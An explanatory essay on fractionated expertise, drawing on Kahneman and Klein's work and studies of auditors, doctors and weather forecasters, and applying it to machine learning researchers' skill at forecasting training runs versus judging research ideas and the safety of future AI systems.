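# Fractionated expertise among machine learning researchers

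## What fractionated expertise means and when skill develops

Fractionated expertise is real skill at some of the tasks in a profession alongside little or no skill at others. The idea is useful for thinking about machine learning researchers, who build and study computer systems that learn from data. An experienced researcher has seen many training runs, the long computations in which a model adjusts its internal numbers to fit its data, and can often tell from the early part of a run roughly how it will end. The same researcher may answer just as quickly and confidently when asked whether AI systems far more capable than people will be safe, although nobody has yet seen how a system behaves when it surpasses its makers in every respect.

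*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, a 2009 paper by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, gave the name "fractionated expertise" to the mix of good and bad judgment often found within a single profession. An earlier review, for example, had listed nurses, physicians and auditors among both the professions with good judgment and those with bad judgment. Klein had spent much of his career admiring experts, including fire commanders who usually thought of only one plan and usually needed only one. Kahneman had spent much of his running experiments in which intuitive judgment went wrong. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed, and they wrote that "the fractionation of expertise is the rule, not an exception."

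That last claim is Kahneman and Klein's belief, which they supported with examples but did not test by counting professions. They have a decent reason for it, though. In a few activities, such as chess, a master never meets a truly new challenge, but in most lines of work a professional eventually faces a task they have had no chance to master, and it may look very much like one they know. In their example, a financial analyst is good at judging whether a company will do well, but that skill does not extend to judging whether its shares are underpriced, because the share price already reflects whatever the public can know. An outsider would take these for the same question, and quite possibly the analyst would too.

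### Valid cues and the chance to learn them

Kahneman and Klein follow Herbert Simon, who studied chess players, in treating skilled intuition as recognition. Simon and William Chase estimated that a chess master has stored between 50,000 and 100,000 patterns. The master sees a promising move much as a child sees that an animal is a dog. Experts may not be able to say which cues led them to an answer. Nurses in one neonatal intensive care unit could pick out infants with dangerous infections before the blood tests came back positive, but at first could not explain how. Researchers took them through particular incidents and found a set of cues, some of them new to the medical literature.

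Kahneman and Klein set two conditions for skilled judgment. If intuition is recognition, there must be something to recognise, and the expert must have had a chance to learn it.

The condition about cues concerns the environment, not the judge. Kahneman and Klein call an environment valid when identifiable cues have stable relationships with later events. A burning building probably gives early signs that it will collapse, while a share price, for the reason above, gives few or no signs of how it will move. A valid environment can still be uncertain. Poker counts as valid because a good player reliably finds the better bets, even though the game is full of chance.

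The condition about learning is that the judge has had prolonged practice with feedback that Kahneman and Klein call "both rapid and unequivocal". How much practice depends on the skill, from a handful of examples for telling dogs from cats to something like 10,000 hours for master-level chess. Even experienced firefighters can fail this condition. Kahneman and Klein mention crews in a skyscraper fire where the structure's heat shielding had been unexpectedly damaged. Cues to the building's state may well have existed, but no one on the crews had ever had a chance to learn them.

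Feedback can also mislead, and the psychologist Robin Hogarth calls environments where it does "wicked." He gives the example of an early twentieth-century physician who predicted which patients on the ward would develop typhoid. The physician checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between. His predictions regularly came true because he was spreading the disease himself.

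The two conditions are not much in dispute. Larrick and Feiler, in a chapter of the handbook *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a clear consensus since the 1990s that such expertise exists but emerges only under specifiable conditions. It is harder to tell which condition was missing when experts fail. Kahneman and Klein discuss the political scientist Philip Tetlock's finding that experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers at long-range political forecasts, and they conclude that the task is impossible because history is too complex. They may be right, but an expert who gets only a few slow and ambiguous answers in a working lifetime would also fail at a task that was merely difficult. The distinction matters because people can sometimes fix a shortage of practice, but more practice does not help where there are no cues.

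Years on the job are a poor substitute for feedback. Kahneman and Klein cite baseball scouts, who had ample opportunity to learn but still gave too much weight to players' looks. A scout may wait years to find out whether a teenager became a good professional, which would explain much of this bias.

### Why confidence does not mark the boundary

Kahneman had early reason to doubt that experts can feel where their skill runs out. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, he assessed candidates for officer training and felt strongly after each assessment that he knew how the candidate would do. Statistics from the officer school later showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate. He named this the illusion of validity.

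Kahneman and Klein's explanation is that sound and unsound intuitions come to mind in the same way, as a single answer that appears quickly. People cannot inspect where the answer came from, so they judge it by how coherent the story is, and a story can be very coherent even when the evidence is thin. Evidence that is flimsy and repetitive is especially good at producing confidence because nothing in it conflicts. Kahneman made the same point in a joint interview with Klein for McKinsey Quarterly, where he added that experts "don't know exactly where the boundaries of their expertise are."

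People faced with a hard question often answer an easier one without noticing. When told that Julie, a graduating student, read fluently at age four, most people guess a grade average about as impressive as her early reading, though the two are only weakly related. They judge how precocious she was and convert that judgment into a grade average. A researcher asked about superhuman AI could easily make the same substitution, without noticing, by relying on an impression of how well today's models behave.

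Knowledge of a subject seems to reduce overconfidence a little. Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2024) pooled 17 studies in *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?* and found that people who know more about a topic are less likely to claim knowledge they do not have, while people who merely think of themselves as experts are more likely to. The journal's note on the paper (OBHDP, 2024) calls the benefit "a modest protection". In *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts*, Han and Dunning (2024) compared the confidence of experts and non-experts in climate science, psychological statistics and investment. The experts were less overconfident overall and more confident in their correct answers. When they were wrong, however, they were at least as confident as non-experts who were wrong. Their confidence also distinguished right answers from wrong ones about as poorly as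 the non-experts' did.

All of that concerns experts working within their specialties. If their confidence is a poor guide there, there is little reason to expect it to be a better one outside them.

### An unfamiliar case and an unfamiliar task

Kahneman and Klein agreed that expertise is fractionated, but they had different people in mind. Klein thinks of an expert whose task stays the same while the situation changes, such as a physician who has made thousands of diagnoses and now meets a patient who fits none of them. He is fairly hopeful about such cases, because noticing that a case is odd is part of the skill, and a good physician who notices will drop the quick answer and search deliberately for the right one.

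Kahneman thinks of a professional who carries knowledge from one task to another. An intelligence analyst may know a great deal about a conflict and have had plenty of feedback on short-term judgments about it. The analyst then makes a long-term judgment with the same knowledge and confidence, although Kahneman and Klein describe feedback on long-term failures as "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". One would expect the analyst to be overconfident in the long-term judgment.

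A machine learning researcher can be in either position. If a training run on a new model design starts to produce numbers that look wrong, an experienced researcher will probably stop and investigate, as in Klein's case. If someone asks the researcher what the finished model will do to employment, the situation is Kahneman's, and the researcher lacks the warning that protects the physician. An expert notices an anomaly because it breaks a familiar pattern. On a task the expert has never practised, there is no familiar pattern to break, so nothing feels wrong.

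Klein adds that weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists typically refuse to give opinions on matters outside their competence. Kahneman and Klein attribute this to standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for error. These professionals also refer people to better-placed experts, as when a structural engineer sends a client to a chemical engineer or to a structural engineer who works with other materials. Researchers can also decline to answer questions about superhuman AI, but they may have difficulty referring people to a better expert, because none of their colleagues has a record of getting such questions right.

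Kahneman and Klein never settled how much weight intuition should get when a question is new but not wholly strange. In the interview, Klein said he would treat a gut feeling as "an important data point" and then test it deliberately. He thought big strategic choices had enough structure for executives' intuitions about them to be worth hearing. Kahneman was warier of experts unless they had dealt with the same thing many times before, as a surgeon has with a common operation. For judgments about AI systems unlike any yet built, Kahneman's view seems the safer default. Klein's advice to test the feeling is sound, but it requires some way of testing it.

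### Four checks on a judgment

Kahneman and Klein's practical advice is to ignore how sure the judge feels and examine the environment and the judge's history with it. For a particular question that comes down to four checks:

- Are there valid cues? Something that a person can observe now must have a stable connection with what happens later.
- How many past cases exist? Someone must have seen the cue and the outcome together, and often enough to tell a pattern from luck.
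- How soon and how clearly does the answer come? A judge who learns the outcome years later, or who can argue about what it was, learns little from it.
- Will the future resemble the past? A pattern that held for every earlier case is worth nothing if the next case breaks it.

The last of these is easy to overlook because judgment can fail even when the other three come out well. Kahneman and Klein raise it when discussing the replacement of human judges with formulas. They write that a formula needs a reliable way of measuring the outcome, a body of similar cases, and a low chance that changing conditions will make it obsolete. A person's learned sense of a task depends on much the same conditions.

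Predicting the final loss of a training run does well on these checks. The loss curve so far is a cue, there are many earlier runs to learn from, the answer is a number available when the run stops, and the next run usually resembles the last unless somebody has changed the recipe. Predicting the safety of superhuman systems does badly. Researchers dispute which cues matter, there are no past cases, and the answer might come late or in a form that people misread. Much of the dispute is about whether such systems will resemble today's.

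A lack of valid cues can't be fixed, but if cues exist and cases are few, people can sometimes create practice cases. Klein's fire commanders built up their stock of patterns from virtual experience as well as real fires. Such practice helps to the extent that the invented cases resemble real ones, so the resemblance check applies here too.

### What a machine learning researcher does all day

The feedback researchers get depends on how they spend their time. In *Automation of AI R&D* (2024), David Owen interviewed eight researchers and engineers for Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI. They described a loop of forming a hypothesis, designing and coding an experiment, running it, reading the results, and starting again. A bug or a strange number halfway through sets off a smaller loop of guesses and tests within the larger one. One interviewee estimated that getting a fairly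 complex method to work takes about five rounds of debugging.

All eight said that engineering and debugging can take a lot of time. Those who worked on large models also had to divide computing power among jobs and monitor the runs for problems. Six stressed that planning and choosing hypotheses are vital to a project, but said they spend relatively little dedicated time on them. Researchers therefore get the least practice at some of the most important decisions.

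Those decisions also get the worst feedback. A fix for a crash either works or does not. Training loss (the number that training reduces, which for a language model measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text) updates constantly during a run. A modest experiment gives a result in hours or days. A researcher may need months or years to learn whether a research direction was a good one, and even then the answer is unclear, because a good idea can fail through poor execution and nobody runs the rejected projects for comparison. Researchers get no feedback on predictions about employment ten years from now or the behavior of machines that nobody has built.

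"Expert in AI" is therefore a very coarse description. Epoch AI's _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026) attempts a finer one, dividing the work at a leading AI company into six categories and more than sixty tasks. It borrows the approach of O*NET, a database that describes American occupations task by task. Watching training runs and fixing them when they go wrong is one small group of these tasks. The paper tries to divide the work more finely wherever a task calls for "taste", such as deciding whether to scale up a particular training recipe, because people disagree about those tasks.

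Owen's interviews date from 2024, before AI agents took over much of the coding. Anthropic claims in its June 2026 report *When AI builds itself* that its model Claude can match or outperform skilled humans at carrying out a well-specified experiment, though large gaps remain in choosing what to aim for. If this developer's account of its own product is even roughly right, researchers are handing over the tasks with quick, clear feedback and keeping those with slow feedback. One of Owen's interviewees had already worried about this, arguing that for work no one has done before, writing the code yourself and seeing every decision is part of doing good research.

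Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, expect that human work could shift towards checking that experiments are sound. They warn that researchers who do less hands-on work could lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors. Kahneman and Klein (2009) raised a related concern, citing evidence that people who supervise algorithms grow passive and less vigilant. Chan and colleagues also see a benefit, since researchers who no longer write code would have more time for oversight. Whether that time builds skill depends on whether the researchers later find out what they missed, and Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how often errors introduced by AI escape human review.

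## Auditors, doctors and weather forecasters

Psychologists have studied the judgment of accountants, doctors and forecasters for far longer than that of machine learning researchers, and their work gives a better idea of the limits of skill within a single job. In *Competence in experts* (1992), the psychologist James Shanteau sorted occupations by how well their members had performed in earlier studies. The good judges included livestock judges, soil judges, grain inspectors, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, accountants and insurance analysts. The poor ones included stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists.

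Shanteau wanted to explain why two groups of researchers disagreed about experts. Decision researchers had mostly studied fields concerned with human behaviour, such as clinical psychology, and had found a lot of bad judgment, while cognitive scientists had mostly studied fields whose subject matter doesn't change, such as physics, and had been impressed. Shanteau argued that each group's conclusion reflected the fields it had studied. His list of features that favour skill includes the predictability and feedback that Kahneman and Klein later stressed, as well as judging objects that stay the same rather than people whose behaviour changes.

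The three double entries suggest that occupation is a crude unit for this. In *Expertise of Court Judges*, Shanteau and Dalgleish (2010) later argued for a finer one, saying that researchers should assess experts on the specific tasks in their field rather than on general traits that experts in every field supposedly share.

How a profession is rated also depends on what its members are compared with. Kahneman and Klein explain that researchers in Klein's tradition compare a professional with the best people in the same job, while those in Kahneman's prefer a comparison with the best available formula. A clinician can beat every novice and still do worse than the formula. In a 1970 study, the psychologist Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He estimated the weight each clinician gave to the test's eleven scales and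 turned those weights into a formula. On new cases, the formulas almost always beat the clinicians they were based on. Because the formulas used the clinicians' own weights, their advantage must have come from applying those weights consistently. Poor performance therefore doesn't prove that a task offers no cues, since the cues may be weak and people may use them inconsistently.

If a professional does one task well and another badly, there are at least three possible reasons. The feedback on the second task may be worse, the event may be harder to predict, or it may have a low base rate, meaning it seldom happens.

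### Auditors and fraud

According to Kahneman and Klein, auditors who are expert with "hard" data such as accounts receivable (money that customers owe) may do much worse with "soft" data such as signs of fraud. They took the example from a personal communication from Shanteau in February 2009, and they cite no experiment that tested auditors on both tasks. The claim is plausible but deserves less weight than the medical results below.

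It is plausible that auditors judge debts better than they detect fraud, because they get clearer feedback on debts. An auditor who doubts that a customer owes a sum can write to the customer and ask, and within a few months the payment either arrives or does not. People who commit fraud try to hide it, and an auditor usually hears nothing after approving accounts, whether they were fraudulent or honest. Larrick and Feiler describe the same gap in feedback in hiring, where managers learn how the people they hired turned out but not how the rejected candidates would have done.

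Fraud is also rare, which would make it hard to identify even if auditors got good feedback. Suppose that 10 sets of accounts in 1,000 are fraudulent, and that an auditor suspects 80% of the fraudulent sets and 10% of the honest ones. The auditor would suspect 8 fraudulent sets and 99 honest ones, so only about one suspicion in thirteen would be right, even though the auditor is eight times as likely to suspect a fraudulent set as an honest one. Kahneman and Klein note that few bank borrowers default, which makes defaulters similarly hard to identify, and that formulas have largely replaced loan officers at this task. They think this change has made lending decisions fairer and faster.

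### Diagnosis and prognosis

Researchers have tested doctors much more directly. Larrick and Feiler describe a 2004 experiment in which physicians diagnosed skin diseases from a photograph, from a written list of everything visible in the photograph, or from the list followed by the photograph. Residents, who were still in training, did better if they read the list first, presumably because it drew their attention to things they would have missed. Family practitioners and dermatologists did worse with the list. Experience seems to have taught them to pick out the relevant features, and the irrelevant items on the list got in the way.

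Doctors' expertise does not extend to every diagnosis. Kahneman and Klein report a review from 2000 that covered 136 comparisons of clinicians with formulas, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology. The formulas did better in 63 comparisons and the clinicians in 8, with no difference in the other 65. The formulas did much better at diagnosing throat infections and gut disorders, among other tasks. Both complaints are common, but doctors may learn less from experience with them than one would think. Most sore throats get better whatever the doctor decides, so the doctor often never finds out whether the diagnosis was right. Larrick and Feiler add that doctors see a biased sample of results, because only some patients come back.

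Prognosis, the forecast of how an illness will go, looks worse still. *Extent and determinants of error in doctors' prognoses in terminally ill patients* (Christakis and Lamont, 2000) compares actual survival with the estimates 343 doctors gave for 468 patients when referring them to five hospice programmes in Chicago. Only 92 of the estimates, or 20%, were accurate by the researchers' criterion, and most of the errors were optimistic. The median estimate was 77 days, while the median survival was 24 days. The university's announcement of the study, *Doctors overestimate survival times for terminal patients* (UChicago Medicine, 2000), gives an average overestimate of 5.3 times the actual survival, though a few very large misses could have raised that average.

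Missing feedback might explain part of this. A doctor who has referred a patient to a hospice may not hear when the patient dies, or may not check the date against the old estimate. Christakis and Lamont found that the most experienced quarter of doctors were the most accurate, which suggests that the skill can be learned. They also found that accuracy fell the longer a doctor had known the patient. Neither missing cues nor missing feedback easily explains that, since a doctor who has known someone for years has more information than a stranger. Attachment may have made these doctors hopeful, although a correlation cannot establish it.

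Clinicians tend to overestimate how long palliative patients will live, but some underestimate it. *A Systematic Review of Predictions of Survival in Palliative Care* collected 17 studies with 4,511 estimates in all, and overestimates outnumbered underestimates by more than two to one. In one study the median prediction was 219 days and the median survival 126. In another, clinicians predicted 25 days for patients who lived for 111, and in a third they were off by only six days. The errors vary too much in direction and size for a hospital to correct them by shortening every estimate.

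Shorter forecasts are not reliably easier. *The accuracy of clinician predictions of survival* uses data on 1,833 patients with incurable cancer whom 431 doctors and 777 nurses assessed. When a doctor and a nurse agreed on whether a patient would live for days, weeks or months, they were right 61.9% of the time. When doctors predicted death within a week, they were right in 77% of cases, and nurses in 79%. However, doctors had predicted only 37% of the deaths that occurred within a week, and nurses 35%.

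Some of those patients may have declined suddenly, without any sign a clinician could have detected. Clinicians may also avoid predicting death until they are nearly certain. They could have caught more of the deaths by giving warnings more freely, but they would also have raised more false alarms. A low detection rate therefore reflects both limited skill and a choice about which mistakes to risk.

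Doctors did much better in a study of prognosis that put the question differently. In *Disarming the guarded prognosis* (Stockler, Tattersall and colleagues, 2005), cancer specialists in Sydney assessed 102 newly referred patients with incurable cancer. For each patient, they imagined a group of similar patients and estimated how long 90%, 50% and 10% of them would live. These estimates were well calibrated. For instance, about 10% of patients died before the time that the specialists expected 90% to reach. Half of all the patients lived for at least a year, so these forecasts covered a considerably longer period than the ones in Chicago.

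A specialist can answer the Sydney question largely from base rates, because it asks how patients like this one usually fare. The Chicago question asked when one particular person would die, and people with the same disease at the same stage die at quite different times. The doctors and patients differed too, so the comparison isn't a clean test. Calibration is also a modest achievement, since a specialist who gave every patient the same three numbers from a good survival table could be perfectly calibrated without being able to tell a patient with two months left from one with two years. Still, doctors can evidently give patients a trustworthy range even if they would probably do badly at naming a date.

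### Rain and hail

Weather forecasters are the standard example of good calibration. *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (1977) concludes from programmes in the United States that forecasters can reliably put their own probabilities on rain and on the day's highest and lowest temperatures. Larrick and Feiler cite work from the same year in which it rained 90% of the time when forecasters had given a 90% chance. In other kinds of judgment, people who say they are 90% sure are typically right about 70% of the time.

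The 90% forecasts are impressive for more than their calibration. In a town where it rains on three days out of ten, a forecaster who announced a 30% chance every morning would be perfectly calibrated but useless. It takes skill to identify the days when rain is 90% likely. Forecasters are well placed to learn this because they make the same kind of forecast every day and know within 24 hours whether it rained.

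Weather forecasters are better at routine predictions of temperature and precipitation than at predicting hail, a finding for which Kahneman and Klein cite a 1997 study by Thomas Stewart, Paul Roebber and Lance Bosart. The people, the training and the atmosphere are the same in both tasks, so the difference must come from the events. If hail falls on one day in a hundred at a given place, a forecaster there sees three or four hail days a year, compared with 365 daily temperatures. The feedback is also poorer, because a hailstorm can be narrow enough to miss every observer, so that a correct forecast is recorded as a false alarm. The early signs of hail may also be weaker than those of rain.

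Forecasters could find out how much lack of practice and weak signs each contribute to poor hail forecasts. Larrick and Feiler recommend practising for rare situations by studying past cases in detail, and a forecaster could go through a hundred old hailstorms in a few weeks. If hail forecasts then improved a great deal, lack of practice was the main problem. If they hardly improved, the signs are probably weak, and forecasters would do better to quote a modest probability.

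### Share prices and football teams

Poor feedback cannot explain Kahneman and Klein's example of the financial analyst, who can judge a company but not whether its shares are underpriced. Few people get faster or clearer feedback than those who predict share prices. They can check their predictions against exact prices every day and practise on decades of records.

Larrick and Feiler attribute the difference to how predictable each task is. They say an analyst can value a share by multiplying the company's earnings by the market's current price-to-earnings ratio. Analysts' valuations tend to agree. But price changes are close to a random walk, in which past movements don't help predict the next one. A weakness in their account of valuation is that if the right price is the one that matches the market's ratio, an analyst who values shares well is to some extent just agreeing with the market.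 Kahneman and Klein's version, in which the analyst judges how well the firm will do commercially, is a better example of skill because sales and profits provide an independent check. However, they offer it as an illustration, not as the result of a study that gave the same analysts both tasks.

Sport has a similar split, and its outcomes are easy to score. Larrick and Feiler report that experts on American football estimate the margin of victory well over a large number of games, but cannot pick the teams that will beat the estimate. Professional teams also have some ability to spot talent, since the college players they choose earlier in the annual draft tend to have better careers. Yet no team is reliably better at choosing than the others, because all of them have paid for much the same expertise. Comparing the teams only with one another would make scouting look like luck, but comparing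 them with novices would show that the scouts know a good deal. Comparisons among machine learning researchers could hide their skill in the same way if they are all about equally skilled.

These results do not fit Shanteau's lists well. Football scouts are personnel selectors, whom he counted among the poor judges, and they predict how young men will behave several years later. Weather, bridge games and horse races all keep changing, yet experienced bridge players and horse bettors, like weather forecasters, are close to perfectly calibrated. Shanteau could fairly reply that sport is an unusual kind of human behaviour, with fixed rules, published scores and a new season every year. But that would mean good judgement depends mostly on repetition and feedback, and little on whether experts are judging objects or people.

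Scores alone did not always correct a profession's mistakes. Baseball records nearly everything, but Larrick and Feiler note that scouts gave too much weight to looks and that professional teams long overvalued a player's speed compared with his patience and power as a hitter. That changed only when analysts began to study the statistics systematically. Members of a profession can agree for a long time and still be wrong, which is one reason to test expertise by outcomes rather than colleagues' opinions.

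Scientists also have split expertise, and their case is closer to machine learning. In 1969 Amos Tversky and Kahneman asked methodologists and statisticians, two of whom had written statistics textbooks, how many cases they would want in various experiments. They could have calculated the answers, but when they relied on intuition they made poor choices and ignored rules they certainly knew. Tversky and Kahneman advised researchers to calculate instead of guessing. A machine learning researcher makes much the same choice when deciding how many times to repeat a training run before believing that one method beats another. The feedback is poor, because a result from too few runs looks just like a sound one until somebody tries to repeat it.

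### Long horizons and earthquakes

Many of the best-known failures of expert judgment concern the distant future, but the experts in the cases above were not consistently better at short-range predictions. Nobody can reliably predict tomorrow's share price, and clinicians miss most of the deaths that are less than a week away. Yet the specialists in Sydney gave good ranges for survival over a year or more, and football scouts have some success predicting whole careers.

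Earthquakes are the clearest counterexample. Seismologists have no reliable way to predict the day, or even the year, of the next large earthquake on a particular fault, but they are much better at estimating how often earthquakes of a given size strike a region over the long run. Suppose a region has one large earthquake per century on average. In the simplest model, where earthquakes arrive at random at a constant rate λ, the chance of at least one in t years is 1 − e^(−λt). With λ at 0.01 per year, the chance of one within thirty years is about 26%, and the chance of one tomorrow is about 1 in 36,500. Over the next thousand years, the expected number is ten, and there is roughly a three in four chance that the true number will be between seven and thirteen.

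The longer question is easier because its answer is a total. The accidents that decide whether a fault slips this year or in forty years greatly affect the date but barely change the count over ten centuries. The specialists in Sydney similarly did better when they described a group of patients instead of one person. Experts who decline to predict when an event will happen may still be able to give a useful estimate of how often such events occur.

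This also limits what Kahneman and Klein's argument about politics can prove. They ask the reader to imagine that Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been conceived female. The twentieth century would have gone very differently, and nobody could say how. That is a good reason to think no one could have forecast the century's particular course, but a weaker reason to think no one could have estimated how often large wars break out. The frequency of wars is still harder to estimate than that of earthquakes, because wars are fewer and their causes change much faster.

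*Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, by Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, describes the most common way to measure a risk, which is to count how often the bad outcome occurs in a well-defined set of cases. It puts an American's yearly risk of dying in an earthquake at 1 in 9 million and in a flood at 1 in 8 million. Such a rate is only as reliable as the set of cases behind it, and an event with no earlier cases can't be measured this way. The method also assumes that conditions stay the same, but people can change the rate of earthquakes in a region, for example by pumping waste water underground.

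A region may have had only one or two very large earthquakes in its recorded history, or none, so seismologists estimate how often they occur from the many small ones. In most regions, earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each one-unit increase in magnitude, a pattern known as the Gutenberg–Richter relation. If N is the yearly number of earthquakes of at least magnitude M, then log₁₀ N = a − bM, where a describes how active the region is and b is usually close to 1. A region with ten earthquakes a year of magnitude 5 or more should therefore have about one a year of magnitude 6 or more, and one of magnitude 7 or more about every ten years. Seismologists can check this relation against small earthquakes every year, but they cannot check it against the largest ones within a working lifetime. The relation must also stop holding at some magnitude, because a fault of limited size cannot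 produce an earthquake of unlimited size. Estimates for the largest earthquakes therefore depend on a judgment about how far the pattern continues, which feedback from smaller ones does not settle.

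## Predicting the next training run

Before a company commits thousands of chips to a training run, its researchers train much smaller models by the same method, fit a curve to the results and predict how well the large run will do. They can be very good at this, and they often see the large run's results within months. They also have to choose what to change next time, such as the data, the model's design or the training procedure, and there is much less evidence that they can tell in advance which change will help.

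### Forecasting the loss

A language model processes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. A loss of 3.2 means the correct token typically had a probability of about 4%, and a loss of 1.7 means about 18%.

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss to compute, data or model size. A common version is

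L(C) = L∞ + a·C^(−b)

Here C is compute, the amount of calculation in the run, and L(C) is the final loss. L∞ is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The number a is the gap between the loss and L∞ when C = 1, and b determines how quickly that gap shrinks as compute grows. Researchers estimate L∞, a and b from small runs.

Suppose L∞ is 1.2, a is 2.0, b is 0.15, and the small run uses one unit of compute. The small run ends with a loss of 3.2. A run with 10,000 times the compute should end at 1.2 + 2.0 × 10,000^(−0.15), which is about 1.70. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 29% of the remaining gap between the loss and L∞, so the first tenfold increase cuts the loss by 0.58 and the fourth by only 0.21.

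If the researchers' estimate of b is slightly off and the true value is 0.14, the large run will end at about 1.75. That 3% error is small for a 10,000-fold extrapolation, which is much of the reason such forecasts work. But the error is larger when measured in compute. With b at 0.14, the company would need about 19,000 units of compute to reach 1.70, nearly twice what it had planned.

Choosing the wrong formula can distort a forecast more than a small error in b. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys published exponents and finds that nearly all studies get about 0.05 when they fit a formula with no floor. With a floor, and with compute split in the best way between model size and training text, the exponent is about 0.154. Both exponents can describe much the same curve. In the invented example, b is 0.15, but the total loss falls roughly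 as C^(−0.094) near the small run and C^(−0.044) near the large run. A researcher who left out the floor and extended the trend from the small run would forecast a loss of 1.35 instead of 1.70. With enough compute, the same formula would predict a loss that no model could reach.

The best-known forecast of this kind appears in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI's researchers fitted a formula, which included a minimum possible loss, to models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training run started, and without looking at any partial results, they used the formula to predict its final loss on a collection of the company's own code that was not in the training data. The prediction was very accurate. But it is only one forecast, and OpenAI published it after the outcome was known, when a company whose forecast had missed would have had less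 reason to write about it.

OpenAI's researchers also did much to make the forecast possible. A run of GPT-4's size was too expensive to tune by trial and error, so they built training methods that behaved the same way at every scale. Researchers can partly create the validity of their environment, which Kahneman and Klein treat as something experts have to accept, as a firefighter accepts how buildings burn. They do this by holding the method fixed and removing whatever makes large runs behave differently from small ones. This probably explains more of the OpenAI researchers' success than any feel for the numbers, because a formula can predict the results once the runs are consistent.

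### Where scaling laws hold and fail

A scaling law applies to one way of training, and it can predict the results well without showing that a better way exists. For example, in 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues published a law for language models that favoured large models trained on relatively little text. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues replaced it with one, usually called the Chinchilla law, that favoured smaller models and more text. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that the change reduced the compute needed to reach the same loss by a factor of 1.75 for models on the scale of GPT-2 and by a factor of 4 for models on the scale of Google's PaLM.

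PaLM and GPT-3 were trained on about 1.4 and 1.7 tokens of text per parameter (an adjustable number in the model), close to what the older law recommended. A company that followed that law could have seen its loss fall as predicted without realizing that it was wasting most of its compute, because it would not have seen the results of training differently. Hiring managers similarly don't see how the candidates they reject would have performed. The loss is also an average over a great deal of text. It can fall smoothly while scores on particular tasks level off or get worse, as Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*.

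Much of the recent work concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. Developers now use it heavily after a model has learned to predict text. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) wrote that the methods for scaling up reinforcement learning remained "more art than science". They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour) to look for a scaling law, mostly by training a fairly small model on mathematics problems.

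Their measure was the pass rate on problems that they had kept out of training. A pass rate cannot go above 100%, so they fitted an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start and A is the ceiling it approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B is the steepness of the climb. To test the curve, Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and extended it to 100,000. They did the same with a larger model, extending the curve from 16,000 GPU-hours to 45,000. Both forecasts closely matched the results.

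These forecasts succeeded, but they were easier than the one for GPT-4. They extended the curve only two or three times beyond the data, compared with 10,000 times for GPT-4, and they predicted the rest of a run already under way. Khatri and colleagues also left roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of their fits because the early results were erratic. Some recipes became unstable beyond about 4,000 GPU-hours, and the forecasts were reliable only for the stable ones. A researcher with an untried recipe therefore has to find out whether the law applies to it before relying on a forecast.

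*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports forecasts over a longer range, up to 100 times the compute, for systems learning to play two games, Starpilot and Craftax. The average score per game was hard to forecast, but Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare their strength, were much more predictable. In Craftax, the overall trend was regular, but the best model size for a given amount of compute did not steadily rise or fall as compute grew. A researcher could therefore predict the trend correctly and still choose the wrong model size for the next run.

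### Choosing between ideas

Researchers usually test an idea in a small run first. Khatri and colleagues found that this can favor the wrong method, because methods that perform better with little compute can perform worse with a lot.

For example, suppose, with invented numbers, that two recipes start from a pass rate of 20% and that B is 1 for both. Recipe X has a ceiling of 50% and makes half of its possible gain in 1,000 GPU-hours. Recipe Y has a ceiling of 60% but needs 4,000 GPU-hours to make half of its gain. After 1,000 GPU-hours, X leads by 35% to 28%. They are equal at 8,000, and by 16,000 Y leads by 52% to 48%. A researcher who stopped both runs at 1,000 GPU-hours would get quick, clear feedback that X is better, which would be misleading about longer runs.

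Khatri and colleagues propose fitting a curve to the early part of each run and comparing the results the curves predict. Researchers can then choose between ideas by making the kind of forecast they are good at, provided they can continue each run long enough to fit a curve.

Their results also suggest that researchers' shared beliefs about what works are not very reliable. Several changes that researchers thought would improve the best achievable performance, such as penalising long answers or changing the order of the training problems, mainly affected how fast the model approached that limit, but calculating the model's last layer with higher numerical precision raised the limit from 52% to 61%.

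Often, though, researchers have to choose between ideas that they have not run. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested how well they choose. To make the comparison fair, it paired ideas from the same conference paper, such as two methods of getting round a model's safety training. It then asked which idea had done better on most of the paper's benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks).

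The human part of the study used 45 pairs from five topics in natural language processing. Wen and colleagues found five researchers with a relevant background for each topic, and about two thirds of the 25 had published on their topic. The researchers read summaries of the ideas that left out the results, and spent an average of nine minutes on each judgment. The majority vote of each group of five was right on 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%), about what chance would give.

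With only 45 pairs, the result is consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from about 35% to 63%, so the experts may have had some skill. But they are unlikely to have had a true accuracy of 75%, which one might have expected from specialists judging work on their own topic.

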